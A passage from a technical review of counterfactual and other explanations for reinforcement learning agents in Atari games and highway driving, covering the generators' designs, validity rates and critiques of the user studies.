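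SAFE-RL thus gives up the guarantee of a plausible scene, which PDCF's designers had valued most. A year earlier, they had argued that image generators cannot provide this guarantee. A saliency map limits where a generator paints but does not ensure that the result obeys the rules of the road. In return, SAFE-RL works where nobody can supply a list of objects.

SAFE-RL's example explanations resemble PDCF's, and one might be especially useful to an engineer. Putting a car in the right-hand lane was enough to change the DQN agent's action from "Faster" to "Idle". Samadi and colleagues explain that the agent was already at top speed, so the two actions were equally likely to begin with. Someone unaware of this could easily conclude that the agent checks the right-hand lane before it accelerates.

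Samadi and colleagues say a user study was outside the scope of their research. They argue that Olson's and Huber's user studies showed that people can understand counterfactuals, and that SAFE-RL's pictures, which contain fewer stray changes, should therefore work at least as well. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the participants in those studies saw pictures that came from other generators and showed video games rather than roads.

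## Non-experts looking for the fault in a Space Invaders agent

The older generator that Samadi and colleagues ran on the highway was made for Atari games. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) describe their goal in building it as acceptance testing by end users, the check a customer makes before taking over a finished system. They imagine a person who watches a replay of the agent, stops it at a key moment and asks for a screen on which the agent would have acted differently. The person then judges from the changes whether the agent responds to the right things.

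Their university, Oregon State, already had an acceptance-testing project in the explanation programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, reports that the project designed its explanations for test pilots. In acceptance testing, an end user such as a test pilot does part of an engineer's job, looking for faults but not opening up the network or retraining it.

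In the 2019 study, participants only rated how well they understood the agent. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked lay people to find a faulty agent.

### How the generator redraws a screen

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of approaching aliens and takes cover under three barriers. Suppose the agent is about to move right, and a viewer wants to see a screen on which it would shoot instead.

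The agent is a network trained with A3C, a relative of A2C in which several copies of the agent play at once. Olson and colleagues split this network into two parts. The larger part, $A$, turns the last four frames, $s$, into a list of 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$, called the agent's latent state. The last layer, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. The latent state holds all the information from the screen that the last layer can use. The latent space is the set of all possible latent states.

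An encoder $E$ compresses the screen separately into only 16 numbers. A generator $G$ then redraws the screen from these 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Training makes the redrawn screen as close as possible to the original by minimising the average of

$$\lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert_2^2$$

With this objective alone, the generator could produce the whole picture from the encoder's output without using the action probabilities. Changing "move right" to "shoot" would then leave the picture unchanged.

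The discriminator $D$ prevents this. It predicts the agent's action probabilities from the encoder's 16 numbers, and training makes it as accurate as possible. At the same time, training adjusts the encoder so that the discriminator's predictions become as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is 0 if the discriminator puts all its probability on one action, and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ if it spreads it evenly over the game's six actions. If this works, the 16 numbers describe only those parts of the screen that have no bearing on the agent's choice. The generator has to get the rest from the action probabilities. If the agent shoots only from certain places, for instance, the generator learns to put the ship in one of those places when the probability of "shoot" is high.

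A weight $\lambda$ sets how much this uncertainty counts in training relative to an accurate picture. If $\lambda$ is too low, changing the action hardly changes the screen. If it is too high, the screens stop looking like the game. Olson and colleagues chose 20.

It remains to choose new action probabilities. Setting "shoot" to 100% and everything else to zero would give the generator an input unlike those the agent produces, and the picture would suffer. Olson and colleagues instead look for a latent state, close to the actual one, that makes the agent shoot. Much of the latent space consists of holes, combinations of numbers that correspond to no realistic screen. To keep the search out of them, another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, compresses $z$ to 128 numbers, $z_w = E_W(z)$, and can expand them again with its decoder $D_W$. Its training keeps similar latent states close together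 and leaves fewer holes between them. The search starts from the actual screen and follows gradients to

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

where $a'$ is the action the viewer asked about. The squared distance keeps the result near the agent's actual latent state. The logarithm falls as the agent's probability of $a'$ rises, from $-0.7$ at 50% to $-2.3$ at 90% and $-4.6$ at 99%. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% is therefore worth up to 2.3 units of extra squared distance.

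Finally, the decoder expands $z_w^*$, and the agent's last layer computes the action probabilities from the result. The generator combines these probabilities with the original 16 numbers to produce an image. In that image, the aliens may stay where they were while the ship moves to a spot from which the agent would shoot.

The search ensures that the agent's last layer prefers "shoot" at the new latent state, but not that the drawn screen would produce that latent state. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed such screens back to the Space Invaders agents from the 2021 study. Only 18% of the screens for the normal agent and 17% of those for the faulty one produced the intended action, about the rate expected from choosing among six actions at random. Olson is a co-author of the 2023 paper, so the test did not come from a rival group. Samadi and colleagues measured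 71% to 96% for the same generator in Pong, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the game or the set-up. For Space Invaders, though, most of the screens seem to have misrepresented what the agent would do.

### Rating the screens for realism

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the generated screens looked real to people. They invited 30 undergraduates and local residents, none of them machine learning experts, to their laboratory. Each person played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 screens in random order from 1 (least realistic) to 6 (most realistic). Ten screens came from the game, ten from the full generator, and ten from a reduced version that generated screens directly from the agent's latent state, without the encoder, discriminator or Wasserstein autoencoder.

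| Source of the screens | Average realism, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Actual game | 4.97 |
| Full generator | 4.00 |
| Reduced generator | 1.93 |

The reduced version shows what the additional networks achieve. Olson and colleagues also tried an existing explanation method that searches over pixels. It returned either the original screen or a picture full of "snow", much as the arithmetic for the highway frames suggests.

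They report no statistically significant difference between the generated and the real screens (p = 0.458), and reasonably conclude that the generated ones came close to looking realistic but had some flaws. The p-value is surprisingly high, because a gap of almost one point among 30 people who each rated both kinds of screen would usually be easy to detect. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't show that the two kinds of screen are equally realistic. The participants gave ratings rather than sorting the screens into real and fake, so the study can't show how many generated screens they would have mistaken for real.

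The same 30 people then watched the agent play, went through a tutorial and looked at ten counterfactual states. Each appeared next to the original screen and a picture highlighting the changes. A formula chose the moments to explain, so the researchers could not pick flattering ones. For each moment, they showed the alternative action that required the largest change in the compressed latent space. This probably makes the differences easier to spot, but a passenger may care more about an action the agent nearly took than about the one furthest from its choice.

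The participants rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing these screens. The ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098). This evidence is weak, and would still be weak with a lower p-value, because people can feel that they understand an agent and be wrong. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object to such ratings in general in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, because the ratings measure users' opinions rather than whether an explanation helps with a given problem.

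Olson and colleagues said in 2019 that they would have preferred an objective measure. The obvious one is how well people predict the agent's next action, but they doubted it because an agent's choices can be counter-intuitive even to someone who has seen an explanation. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), which Olson co-wrote, supports their doubts. It found that people who saw two kinds of explanation together sometimes predicted the next action worse than all the other groups. For their later study, Olson and colleagues asked people to find the agent's fault instead.

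### Which agent cannot see its ship?

The study used two Space Invaders agents, one trained normally and one trained with the player's own ship hidden from its input. The faulty agent's input included the aliens, barriers and shots, but gave no direct indication of where the ship was. A person watching the game saw the ship as usual.

Sixty non-experts took part, in two groups of 30. Everyone watched both agents play and said which one was faulty, then saw explanations of both agents and answered again. One group saw the generator's counterfactual states. The other group saw nearest neighbours, which are real screens from recorded play. A nearest neighbour is the screen most similar to the current one, out of all those on which the agent took the other action.

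| Explanation | Right after the video alone | Right after the explanations | Named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The rise from 57% to 90%, or from 17 people to 27, compares the same 30 people before and after they saw the generated screens. The study had no separate group without explanations to compare them with.

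A before-and-after comparison alone can't rule out that people improved because they had a second try and more time to think. The nearest-neighbour group also had a second try, but it did not improve. After the explanations, 27 of 30 people in the counterfactual group were correct, compared with 14 of 30 in the nearest-neighbour group. If the type of explanation made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. The nearest-neighbour group's decline from 19 to 14 is small enough to be due to chance.

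The nearest neighbours did surprisingly badly. They are real screens, so they obey every rule of the game, and they are always valid because the agent took the other action on them. The generated screens looked less real, and most of them were invalid by Huber and colleagues' measurements.

The generated screens were better at leaving irrelevant things unchanged. The ship's position doesn't affect the faulty agent's choice of action, so the encoder can keep it among the 16 numbers that stay fixed. The aliens and shots change from one screen to the next, but the ship stays where it was. For the normal agent, the ship moves too. Huber and colleagues give much the same explanation, and in the examples they show, their own generator also left the ship in place for the faulty agent. A viewer who repeatedly sees the ship stay put can work out that the agent ignores it, even if a given screen would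 not really have made the agent shoot.

A nearest neighbour comes from a different moment of play, so everything on the screen may have moved, including the ship, which the agent cannot see. A viewer who compares it with the original could reasonably conclude that the ship's position mattered to the agent. This would explain why only 17% of the group shown nearest neighbours could name the flaw, but Olson and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by showing nearest neighbours with the ship pasted back into its original place.

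If the account is right, sparsity helped these viewers more than validity or plausibility did. Huber and colleagues found that the generator left 89% of pixel values unchanged for the normal agent and 94% for the faulty one. In the highway environment, the same generator changed about 89% or more of the pixels, and a viewer could hardly notice one object standing still in a picture where nearly everything is slightly different.

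### A tester's finding and an engineer's repair

Engineers are usually asked to find which of two agents is faulty, but lay people did it well after looking at some pictures. This may be enough for acceptance testing, because a customer who finds that an agent ignores its own ship can refuse delivery and leave the repair to the supplier.

However, the test was much easier than a real acceptance test. The participants could compare the faulty agent with a sound one, and they knew they were looking for a fault. A customer normally has one agent and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. The customer also needs to avoid rejecting sound agents, and asking people to choose between two agents doesn't measure how often they would reject a sound one. A fairer trial would show each person a single agent, sound in half the cases, and ask whether to accept it.

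The planted fault also suited the method. It removed one object from the agent's view, and viewers can spot that kind of fault by noticing that the object doesn't change. If an agent instead saw the enemy's shots but misjudged how fast they fall, the shots would change from screen to screen for both the faulty agent and the sound one, and the viewer would have to notice that they change in the wrong way. Huber and colleagues make this point, arguing that explanations for harder tasks must convey how objects need to change as well as which ones.

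At least 9 of the 27 people who picked the right agent couldn't name the exact flaw. They knew enough to reject the agent but could have told the supplier little about what was wrong with it. The 18 who named the flaw described a symptom that could have several causes. A programmer might have cropped the bottom of the screen by mistake, a step that shrinks the picture might have erased the ship, or the network might receive the ship's image but have learned to ignore it. Each cause needs a different repair, but the counterfactual states would look much the same in all three cases. The participants did not look for the cause in the code or repair anything. Gunning and Aha list identifying errors and correcting them as separate items in DARPA's scheme for evaluating explanations, and Olson and colleagues tested only identification.

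No engineers took part, so the study can't show whether they would have found the fault faster or needed the pictures at all. An engineer who suspected a blind spot could delete the ship from a few hundred screens and count how often the agent's action changed. Lay people usually can't run such a test, so the pictures may be more useful to them.

Non-experts need some preparation to use counterfactual explanations. Many participants in the 2019 study were new to the idea of a counterfactual, and Olson and colleagues found that a guided, in-person tutorial helped clear up the confusion. A test pilot could get such training, but a passenger glancing at a display in a taxi will not.

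### A screen with two submarines

The generator made the same kind of mistake in Seaquest as it did with the extra paddle in Pong. The player steers one submarine, but one of Olson and colleagues' counterfactual states for the game contains two.

A lay viewer who has learned that the picture shows what would have changed the agent's action may conclude that the agent would have turned if a second submarine had appeared. That situation never arises, so the conclusion would not help anyone predict the agent. A viewer who knows the game well may dismiss the picture and perhaps stop believing the others.

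An engineer who knows how the generator works can read the same picture differently. The encoder's 16 numbers were supposed to exclude anything related to the action, but they probably still included the submarine's position. The new action probabilities were associated with a submarine in another place, so the generator drew both submarines. If so, the picture suggests that the agent's choice of action is linked to the submarine's position and that the encoder's training was incomplete. The engineer could test this by erasing each submarine in turn and running the agent on the result.

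Missing objects are harder to notice than extra ones. Olson and colleagues report that small objects such as shots tend to disappear from the generated screens. The training objective probably encourages this, because it adds up squared errors over all pixels. With brightness running from 0 to 1, leaving out a white four-pixel shot adds 4 × 1² = 4 to the error, while drawing a 1,000-pixel block of aliens too dark by 0.1 adds 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. Correcting the aliens' brightness therefore reduces the error more than drawing the shot does.

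A Space Invaders screen without a shot looks normal, so a viewer has no reason to distrust it. If the agent's action changes from "move right" to "shoot" and an enemy shot has disappeared, the viewer would naturally assume that the agent was dodging. This may be true, or the generator may have failed to draw the shot. Highlighting the changes would make the problem worse by drawing attention to the missing shot. An engineer can check by putting the shot back and running the agent again. Olson and colleagues note that losing small objects could matter more in a game like Pong, where the small object is the ball.

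Realism ratings do not detect this kind of error, because a screen can look real and still mislead. For end users, a program could compare the objects on each generated screen with those on the original and hold back any screen where a ship has doubled or a shot has vanished without affecting the agent's action. Engineers would want to keep the rejected screens because they show where the generator, or possibly the agent, has gone wrong.

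## Telling apart Pacman agents trained for different goals

The Space Invaders participants had to find the agent that could not see its own ship. People choosing an agent for their own use will more often choose between agents that work properly but pursue different goals, such as a driving agent that hurries and one that keeps to the right-hand lane. Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states also help with this choice. They built a new generator, GANterfactual-RL, and used it to explain three agents that play the Atari game Ms Pacman (Pacman for short).

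In Pacman, the player steers a figure through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the four larger power pills briefly turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them. A normal pill is worth 10 points and a power pill 50, while the blue ghosts are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 in succession. Eating all four ghosts after one power pill therefore earns 3,000 points, as much as 300 normal pills.

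The three agents play the same game but learned from different rewards. The scores and survival times are averages over 50 games.

| Agent | Reward in training | Score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own points | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | Only for eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | 1 for every step without dying to a ghost | 944 | 6,490 |

### Translating a screen from one action to another

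Software that turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra has to change the animal and leave the background alone. Huber and colleagues treat an agent's actions like the two animals. All the screens on which the agent takes action $a_i$ form one group, called a domain:

$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

Translating a screen from the "left" domain to the "up" domain should then give a counterfactual state for "up".

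Earlier translation networks handled one pair of domains at a time. The Pacman agents have five actions (the four directions and doing nothing), so this approach would require 5 × 4 = 20 generators, one to translate from each action to each other action. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) avoided this for photographs of faces by giving a single generator the picture and a label for the target domain, such as "blond" or "angry". The target label is chosen at random during training, so the generator learns every translation. In GANterfactual-RL the label is an action, so a viewer can ask "why not up?" or "why not left?" and get a different screen for each.

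The generator $G$ trains against a discriminator $D$, which has two outputs. One, $D_{src}$, scores how real a screen looks, and the other, $D_{cls}$, predicts which action the agent would take on it. The generator tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, falls as the generated screens become harder to distinguish from real ones. The other two are

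$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\bigr] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\bigr]$$

The classification term pushes the generator towards screens that $D_{cls}$ classifies as the wanted action $a'$. The term is about 0.1 when $D_{cls}$ gives that action a 90% chance, and 2.3 when it gives a 10% chance. The reconstruction term requires that a screen translated to "up" and then back to its original action $a$ match the original screen, so the generator can't simply discard the positions of the remaining pills.

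The reconstruction term penalises lost information rather than change. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator changes only what matters to the agent's choice, although Huber and colleagues write that it forces this. In a symmetrical maze, a generator that mirrored the whole screen would turn many "left" screens into convincing "right" screens, and mirroring them again would restore the originals exactly. All three terms would be low even though nearly everything on the screen had moved. A network that processes an image patch by patch is unlikely to learn to do this, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

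GANterfactual-RL uses the agent only to label the training screens with actions. $D_{cls}$ learns to predict those actions, and the generator learns to make screens that $D_{cls}$ assigns to the intended action. The method therefore needs no access to the agent's weights, and Huber and colleagues applied it to agents trained with three different algorithms. Like the student network in PDCF, $D_{cls}$ can be wrong about the agent, but GANterfactual-RL doesn't check its finished screens on the agent itself. During training it does check them on $D_{cls}$, which imitates the agent, while Olson's generator is trained without any such check.

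### How often the screens change the agent's action

Each cell below gives the share of valid counterfactuals, then the share of pixel values that the generator left unchanged.

| Agent | Olson's generator | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, blue-ghost | 28%, 33% | 59%, 73% |
| Pacman, power-pill | 20%, 32% | 49%, 70% |
| Pacman, fear-ghost | 20%, 32% | 46%, 45% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18%, 89% | 70%, 97% |
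| Space Invaders, faulty | 17%, 94% | 53%, 96% |

Olson's generator did no better than chance for two of the Pacman agents. With five actions, screens unrelated to the target action would still succeed about 20% of the time. Saulières prints an example in which Olson's generator was supposed to show when the agent would go left, but Pacman is missing from the screen. In GANterfactual-RL's version, Pacman is partly visible.

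The new generator has a large lead here, but when Samadi and colleagues ran both generators on the highway and in Pong, Olson's had the higher validity in five of the six cases.

The test itself may also have caused some of the failures. The agent takes four frames as input, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the agent four copies of each generated frame, so nothing in its input moved.

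The training data mattered as well. Huber and colleagues recorded 400,000 screens per agent, then removed duplicates and kept equal numbers for each action. When they skipped this cleaning and related steps for the blue-ghost agent, validity fell from 59% to 45%. For the fear-ghost agent, the cleaning left only 40,580 screens, less than a fifth of the number left for either other agent, which may be why its counterfactuals were the worst.

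*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts the method to work on lists of numbers and tests it on an agent that moves bikes between stations in a simulated hire scheme. After more than half a day of training, the method produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond, but 18% of them broke the scheme's rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. No users took part, so we don't know whether the speed or the broken rules would have mattered more to them.

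### Recognising the goal and choosing the agent

Huber and colleagues recruited 90 people for a user study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into three equal groups. Everyone first played Pacman and passed a quiz on its rules. They then saw five screens for each agent, along with the action it took in each. A program called HIGHLIGHTS-Div had picked screens where the choice of action made a big difference to the agent's expected return. One group saw only these screens, while the other two also saw a counterfactual for each, from Olson's generator or from GANterfactual-RL, and could move a slider to fade from the original screen to the changed one.

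Participants could not choose the alternative action themselves, although that free choice is the method's main convenience. The researchers fixed the alternative beforehand. In a corridor it was turning round, and at a junction it was another direction chosen at random. A participant who wondered why Pacman had not gone up might have got an answer about going left.

To measure understanding, Huber and colleagues asked participants which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants could pick up to two from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. For each agent, they earned a point if they picked the right object, either alone or with Pacman. Someone choosing at random among the 21 possible answers would score about 0.3 out of 3 on average.

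The group with only the screens averaged 0.80 points out of 3, the group with Olson's counterfactuals 1.18, and the group with GANterfactual-RL 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group scored statistically significantly higher than both the screens-only group (p = 0.001) and the Olson group (p = 0.038). The evidence that Olson's counterfactuals helped is weaker. Huber and colleagues had predicted that these would mislead people, and they used a one-sided test for that effect only. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of roughly 0.09.

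Huber and colleagues excluded people who gave nonsensical answers, hurried, or never looked at a counterfactual, and only the groups with counterfactuals could fail the last check. They excluded nobody from the screens-only group, two people from Olson's group and seven from the GANterfactual-RL group. This could have left the group that did best, GANterfactual-RL, with the most attentive people. But even if all seven had been kept and scored zero, that group would still have averaged 1.27, so the exclusions probably don't account for the whole gain.

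For each pair of agents, the participants then chose which one should play on their behalf to score more points and which to survive longer. Only five of these six questions counted, because the blue-ghost and power-pill agents survive about equally long. Neither kind of counterfactual significantly improved the participants' choices. For GANterfactual-RL, the one-sided p-values were 0.852 against the screens alone and 0.876 against Olson's generator. Values this far above 0.5 mean that its group did, if anything, slightly worse than the others. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially since one group had 23 people left and the researchers had calculated that it needed 28.

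Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing an agent requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. People often assume that a player who survives longer will score more points, but the fear-ghost agent survives nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent and scores less than half as much. A participant who recognises all three agents' goals but believes that survival brings points will answer both survival questions correctly, then wrongly pick the fear-ghost agent in two of the three questions about points. That participant gets at most three of the five answers right, compared with an average of two and a half from guessing.

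The counterfactuals also didn't make people more satisfied. On a five-point scale, satisfaction after the first task averaged 3.77 with the screens alone and 3.20 with Olson's counterfactuals, a significant difference. The GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied than either of the others. In a test for higher satisfaction than the screens-only group, its p-value was 0.996, so a test for lower satisfaction would almost certainly have been significant. The GANterfactual-RL group therefore understood the agents best but was less satisfied than the group that received no explanation. Some people complained of visual flaws in the pictures, which also take effort to interpret.

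### Why a few decisions may not show the goal

In the Space Invaders study, a viewer could find the fault by noticing that one object never changed. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents (2017)* gave non-experts a similar task using saliency maps for Breakout. One of its two agents relied on hint pixels planted on the screen, and about two thirds of participants noticed this with the maps. The three Pacman agents all see the whole maze and respond to the ghosts, so no similar clue separates them, and a viewer has to work out how each object affects each agent.

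A single counterfactual is often consistent with every goal. Huber and colleagues describe an agent that takes a detour on its way to a pill. When a nearby ghost is removed, the agent takes the direct path, and they conclude that it was afraid of the ghost. This helps explain the detour, but all three agents lose future reward if they die, so any of them might have avoided that ghost. A counterfactual helps identify an agent's goal only where agents with different goals would produce different counterfactuals.

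The same is true of a screen on which Pacman turns towards a power pill. The power-pill agent does this to get the pill itself, the blue-ghost agent does it to make the ghosts edible, and the fear-ghost agent may do it for protection from them. The agents differ in whether Pacman then heads for another power pill, hunts the ghosts or keeps its distance from them, but a counterfactual state doesn't show those next few seconds.

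The counterfactuals may also have been wrong about the agent. If the screens in the study were typical, only two or three of the five for each agent were valid. Huber and colleagues could have run each screen through the agent and replaced the invalid ones, since generating a new screen takes about a hundredth of a second. The study would be worth repeating that way, because the present result could reflect the limits of counterfactual states in general or just those of this generator.

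Explanations that show where an agent is heading seem better suited to identifying its goal. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) asked people whether a small Pacman agent was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost. Participants answered more accurately when they saw the intermediate states the agent was heading for than when they saw rules grouped by action. Most participants had technical backgrounds, so the result may not hold for end users in general.

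Another approach is to show the agent's priorities directly. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that estimate the return separately for each part of the reward, and add up the parts to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Bars on the screen showed how much reward the agent expected from each source, such as normal pills or blue ghosts. The bars helped people rank the agents' priorities both in Pacman and on a simulated highway, where one agent valued speed most and another the right-hand lane. Priorities of similar weight were still hard to rank. For an agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw the bars at decisive moments ranked the two correctly 55% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw only videos of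 ordinary moments.

Huber and colleagues put the score in their understanding task at 60% of the maximum for these reward decomposition bars and 50% for their own counterfactuals, although the counterfactual score of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Huber (2024) points out in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that someone has to build the decomposition into the agent, and that its reward has to divide into meaningful parts. A customer who receives a finished agent can't add the bars but could still generate counterfactuals.

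### Four other ways to explain a Pacman agent

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested participants only on whether they could recognise an agent's goal, an idea already outlined in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation*. They trained four Pacman agents. One earned reward for eating dots (the normal pills), one for eating power pills and blue ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so it learned to get itself killed.

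A hundred people recruited online each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual. In each question, they saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose which of the four goals the agent had been trained for, and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
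|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that looked ahead did better than the two that covered only the next action, which fits the argument about power pills. But only the video worked for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating power pills and ghosts. The reward forecast beat guessing mostly because of the agent that sought death. People identified that agent 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30%.

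Towers and colleagues had no group that simply watched the agent play on from the situation in question, so the video's success doesn't show that retrieving a similar moment from training adds anything to ordinary watching. None of the four explanations they tested was a counterfactual, so the study also can't show whether counterfactuals work better or worse than videos.

Confidence rose with accuracy only for the video, where people were right in 49% of their neutral answers, 56% of their confident ones and 60% of their very confident ones. With the sentence about the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers but right in only about 28% of those. They rated their understanding of these sentences almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. A sentence such as "the agent will move left"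 is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent's goal.

Towers and colleagues present the task as a simulation of debugging, but their participants were members of the public. An engineer debugging an agent usually knows which reward the agent learned from and wants to find out why its behaviour departs from that reward. An end user, or an engineer who takes over somebody else's agent, is more likely to have to infer the goal from behaviour.

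### What a person choosing between agents needs

Huber opens his dissertation with a drive in his father's new car, which read traffic signs and adjusted its speed. At one point it slowed down far more than necessary. Huber and his father could not tell whether it had misread a sign, had a fault in its cruise control, or had seen a sign they had missed. A counterfactual could have helped them find the cause, for example by showing that the car would have kept its speed with a particular sign removed. Someone choosing between that car and another would learn little from the same answer, since both cars may slow down for signs.

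To choose between agents, a person needs to see where they act differently. In Huber and colleagues' study, each agent's screens came from its own games, so participants had to compare behaviour across different situations. The comparison would be much easier if participants saw all three agents in the same situations, chosen because the agents act differently in them. For example, two highway-driving agents might both wait for a car on the left to pass and then overtake a truck. They would differ only afterwards, when one returned to the right-hand lane and the other stayed in the left lane to keep its speed.

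The person also needs to know how the agent's goal relates to their own. Average scores and survival times would have been enough to answer the study's five questions. Someone who wants points, for example, should pick an agent that averages 2,036 over one that averages 944, whatever their strategies. Huber and colleagues had good reason to hide the score, because they were testing explanations, but a real customer should ask for such figures first. Explanations become more useful when the figures don't cover the customer's situation, for example when someone wants to use a driving agent on roads unlike those its maker tested it on. The customer then has to predict the agent's behavior from its priorities.

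## Showing what would have followed from another driving action

A customer choosing between two driving agents learns most from situations in which the agents act differently. Amitai and Amir's program DISAGREEMENTS finds these situations and shows both agents' paths from the point where they diverge. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapts the program to a single agent. The resulting method, COViz (counterfactual outcome visualisation), shows the agent's own course alongside the one that would have followed from a different action.

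COViz shows what would have followed from a different action in the same situation, whereas PDCF and the image generators changed the situation until the agent's action changed. In the highway scene with the truck, a viewer would see the agent's green car slow down while a red rectangle, which starts around the car, moves into the left lane.

### Which moment, and which other action

Amitai and colleagues let each agent drive 200 complete runs and generated a counterfactual course for every step. At each step, the program saves the simulator's state, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and then lets it follow its own policy. After seven steps, the program reloads the saved state, and the run continues with the agent's preferred action.

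The agents are a variant of DQN, so the second-best action is the one with the second-highest estimated return. If the estimates are 20 for "Slower", 19.5 for "Idle" and 17 for "Left", COViz shows what would have followed from "Idle". A passenger who wondered why the car did not overtake would instead see what would have happened if it had held its speed. Amitai and colleagues assume that the second-best action is the most relevant one for non-experts because the agent was most likely to take it instead. COViz could let viewers choose the action, but they left that for future work.

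Nobody can watch thousands of clips, so the program ranks the moments by how much the choice mattered:

$$Im(s_i) = \bigl|V(s^p_{i+k}) - V(s^q_{i+k})\bigr|$$

Here $s^p_{i+k}$ is the state the agent reaches $k$ steps after its own choice, $s^q_{i+k}$ is the state it reaches $k$ steps after the other action, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of the return from a state onwards. If the agent estimates a return of 60 from the end of its own course and 45 from the end of the other, the moment scores 15. Participants in the user studies saw the four highest-scoring moments for each agent, excluding clips that overlapped too much.

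This ranking relies on the agent's own estimates, which is fine for showing the agent's preferences but risky for finding its faults. Suppose an agent has wrongly learned that tailgating is harmless. A course on which it tailgates and one on which it keeps its distance will end with similar values, so the program will skip a moment that an engineer would want to see. The formula also ignores what happens before the end of each course. If the other action slows the agent for five steps but both courses end in the same place, the moment scores zero.

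Amitai and colleagues first tried picking moments where the agent's estimates for two actions differed most, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This worked badly because the agent immediately undid the forced action, so the two courses looked almost the same. The agent's own policy takes over after a single step, so an agent that wants the right-hand lane will steer back after being pushed to the left. The clip then shows how the agent recovers from a lapse rather than what a driver who wanted to overtake would have achieved. Van der Waa and colleagues' method avoids this by letting a different policy control the alternative course. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing several actions in a row, which is closer to the methods that search for a sequence of actions that would have averted a failure.

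### What the simulator contributes

The outcome shown in a COViz clip, like any counterfactual outcome, depends on how the simulated drivers react, so the red rectangle may pass the truck safely in one simulator and crash in another.

Randomness can also make a single clip misleading. If cutting in at a certain moment leads to a crash in one run out of ten, a single clip will show a safe lane change nine times out of ten, and the viewer will conclude that the agent was too timid. An engineer can repeat the forced action a hundred times and count the crashes. A passenger would need a program to do this and add the result to the clip. A moment recorded from a real car can't be rerun, so someone would first have to rebuild the scene in a simulator.

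### Reward decomposition, with numbers

A clip shows where each action leads but not why the agent chose one over another. If the agent's own course leaves the car driving fast in the right-hand lane, the agent may have chosen it for the lane, the speed or both. Reward decomposition bars, which Septon and colleagues had already tried on Pacman and highway agents, can separate the two. Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced the bars as an explanation, using a network with shared lower layers and a separate output branch for each part of the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues had designed this kind of network to speed up learning.

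Here is an invented example, in which an agent behind a slow truck compares two actions:

| Expected return from | "Left" | "Slower" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 30 | 22 | +8 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 6 | +3 |
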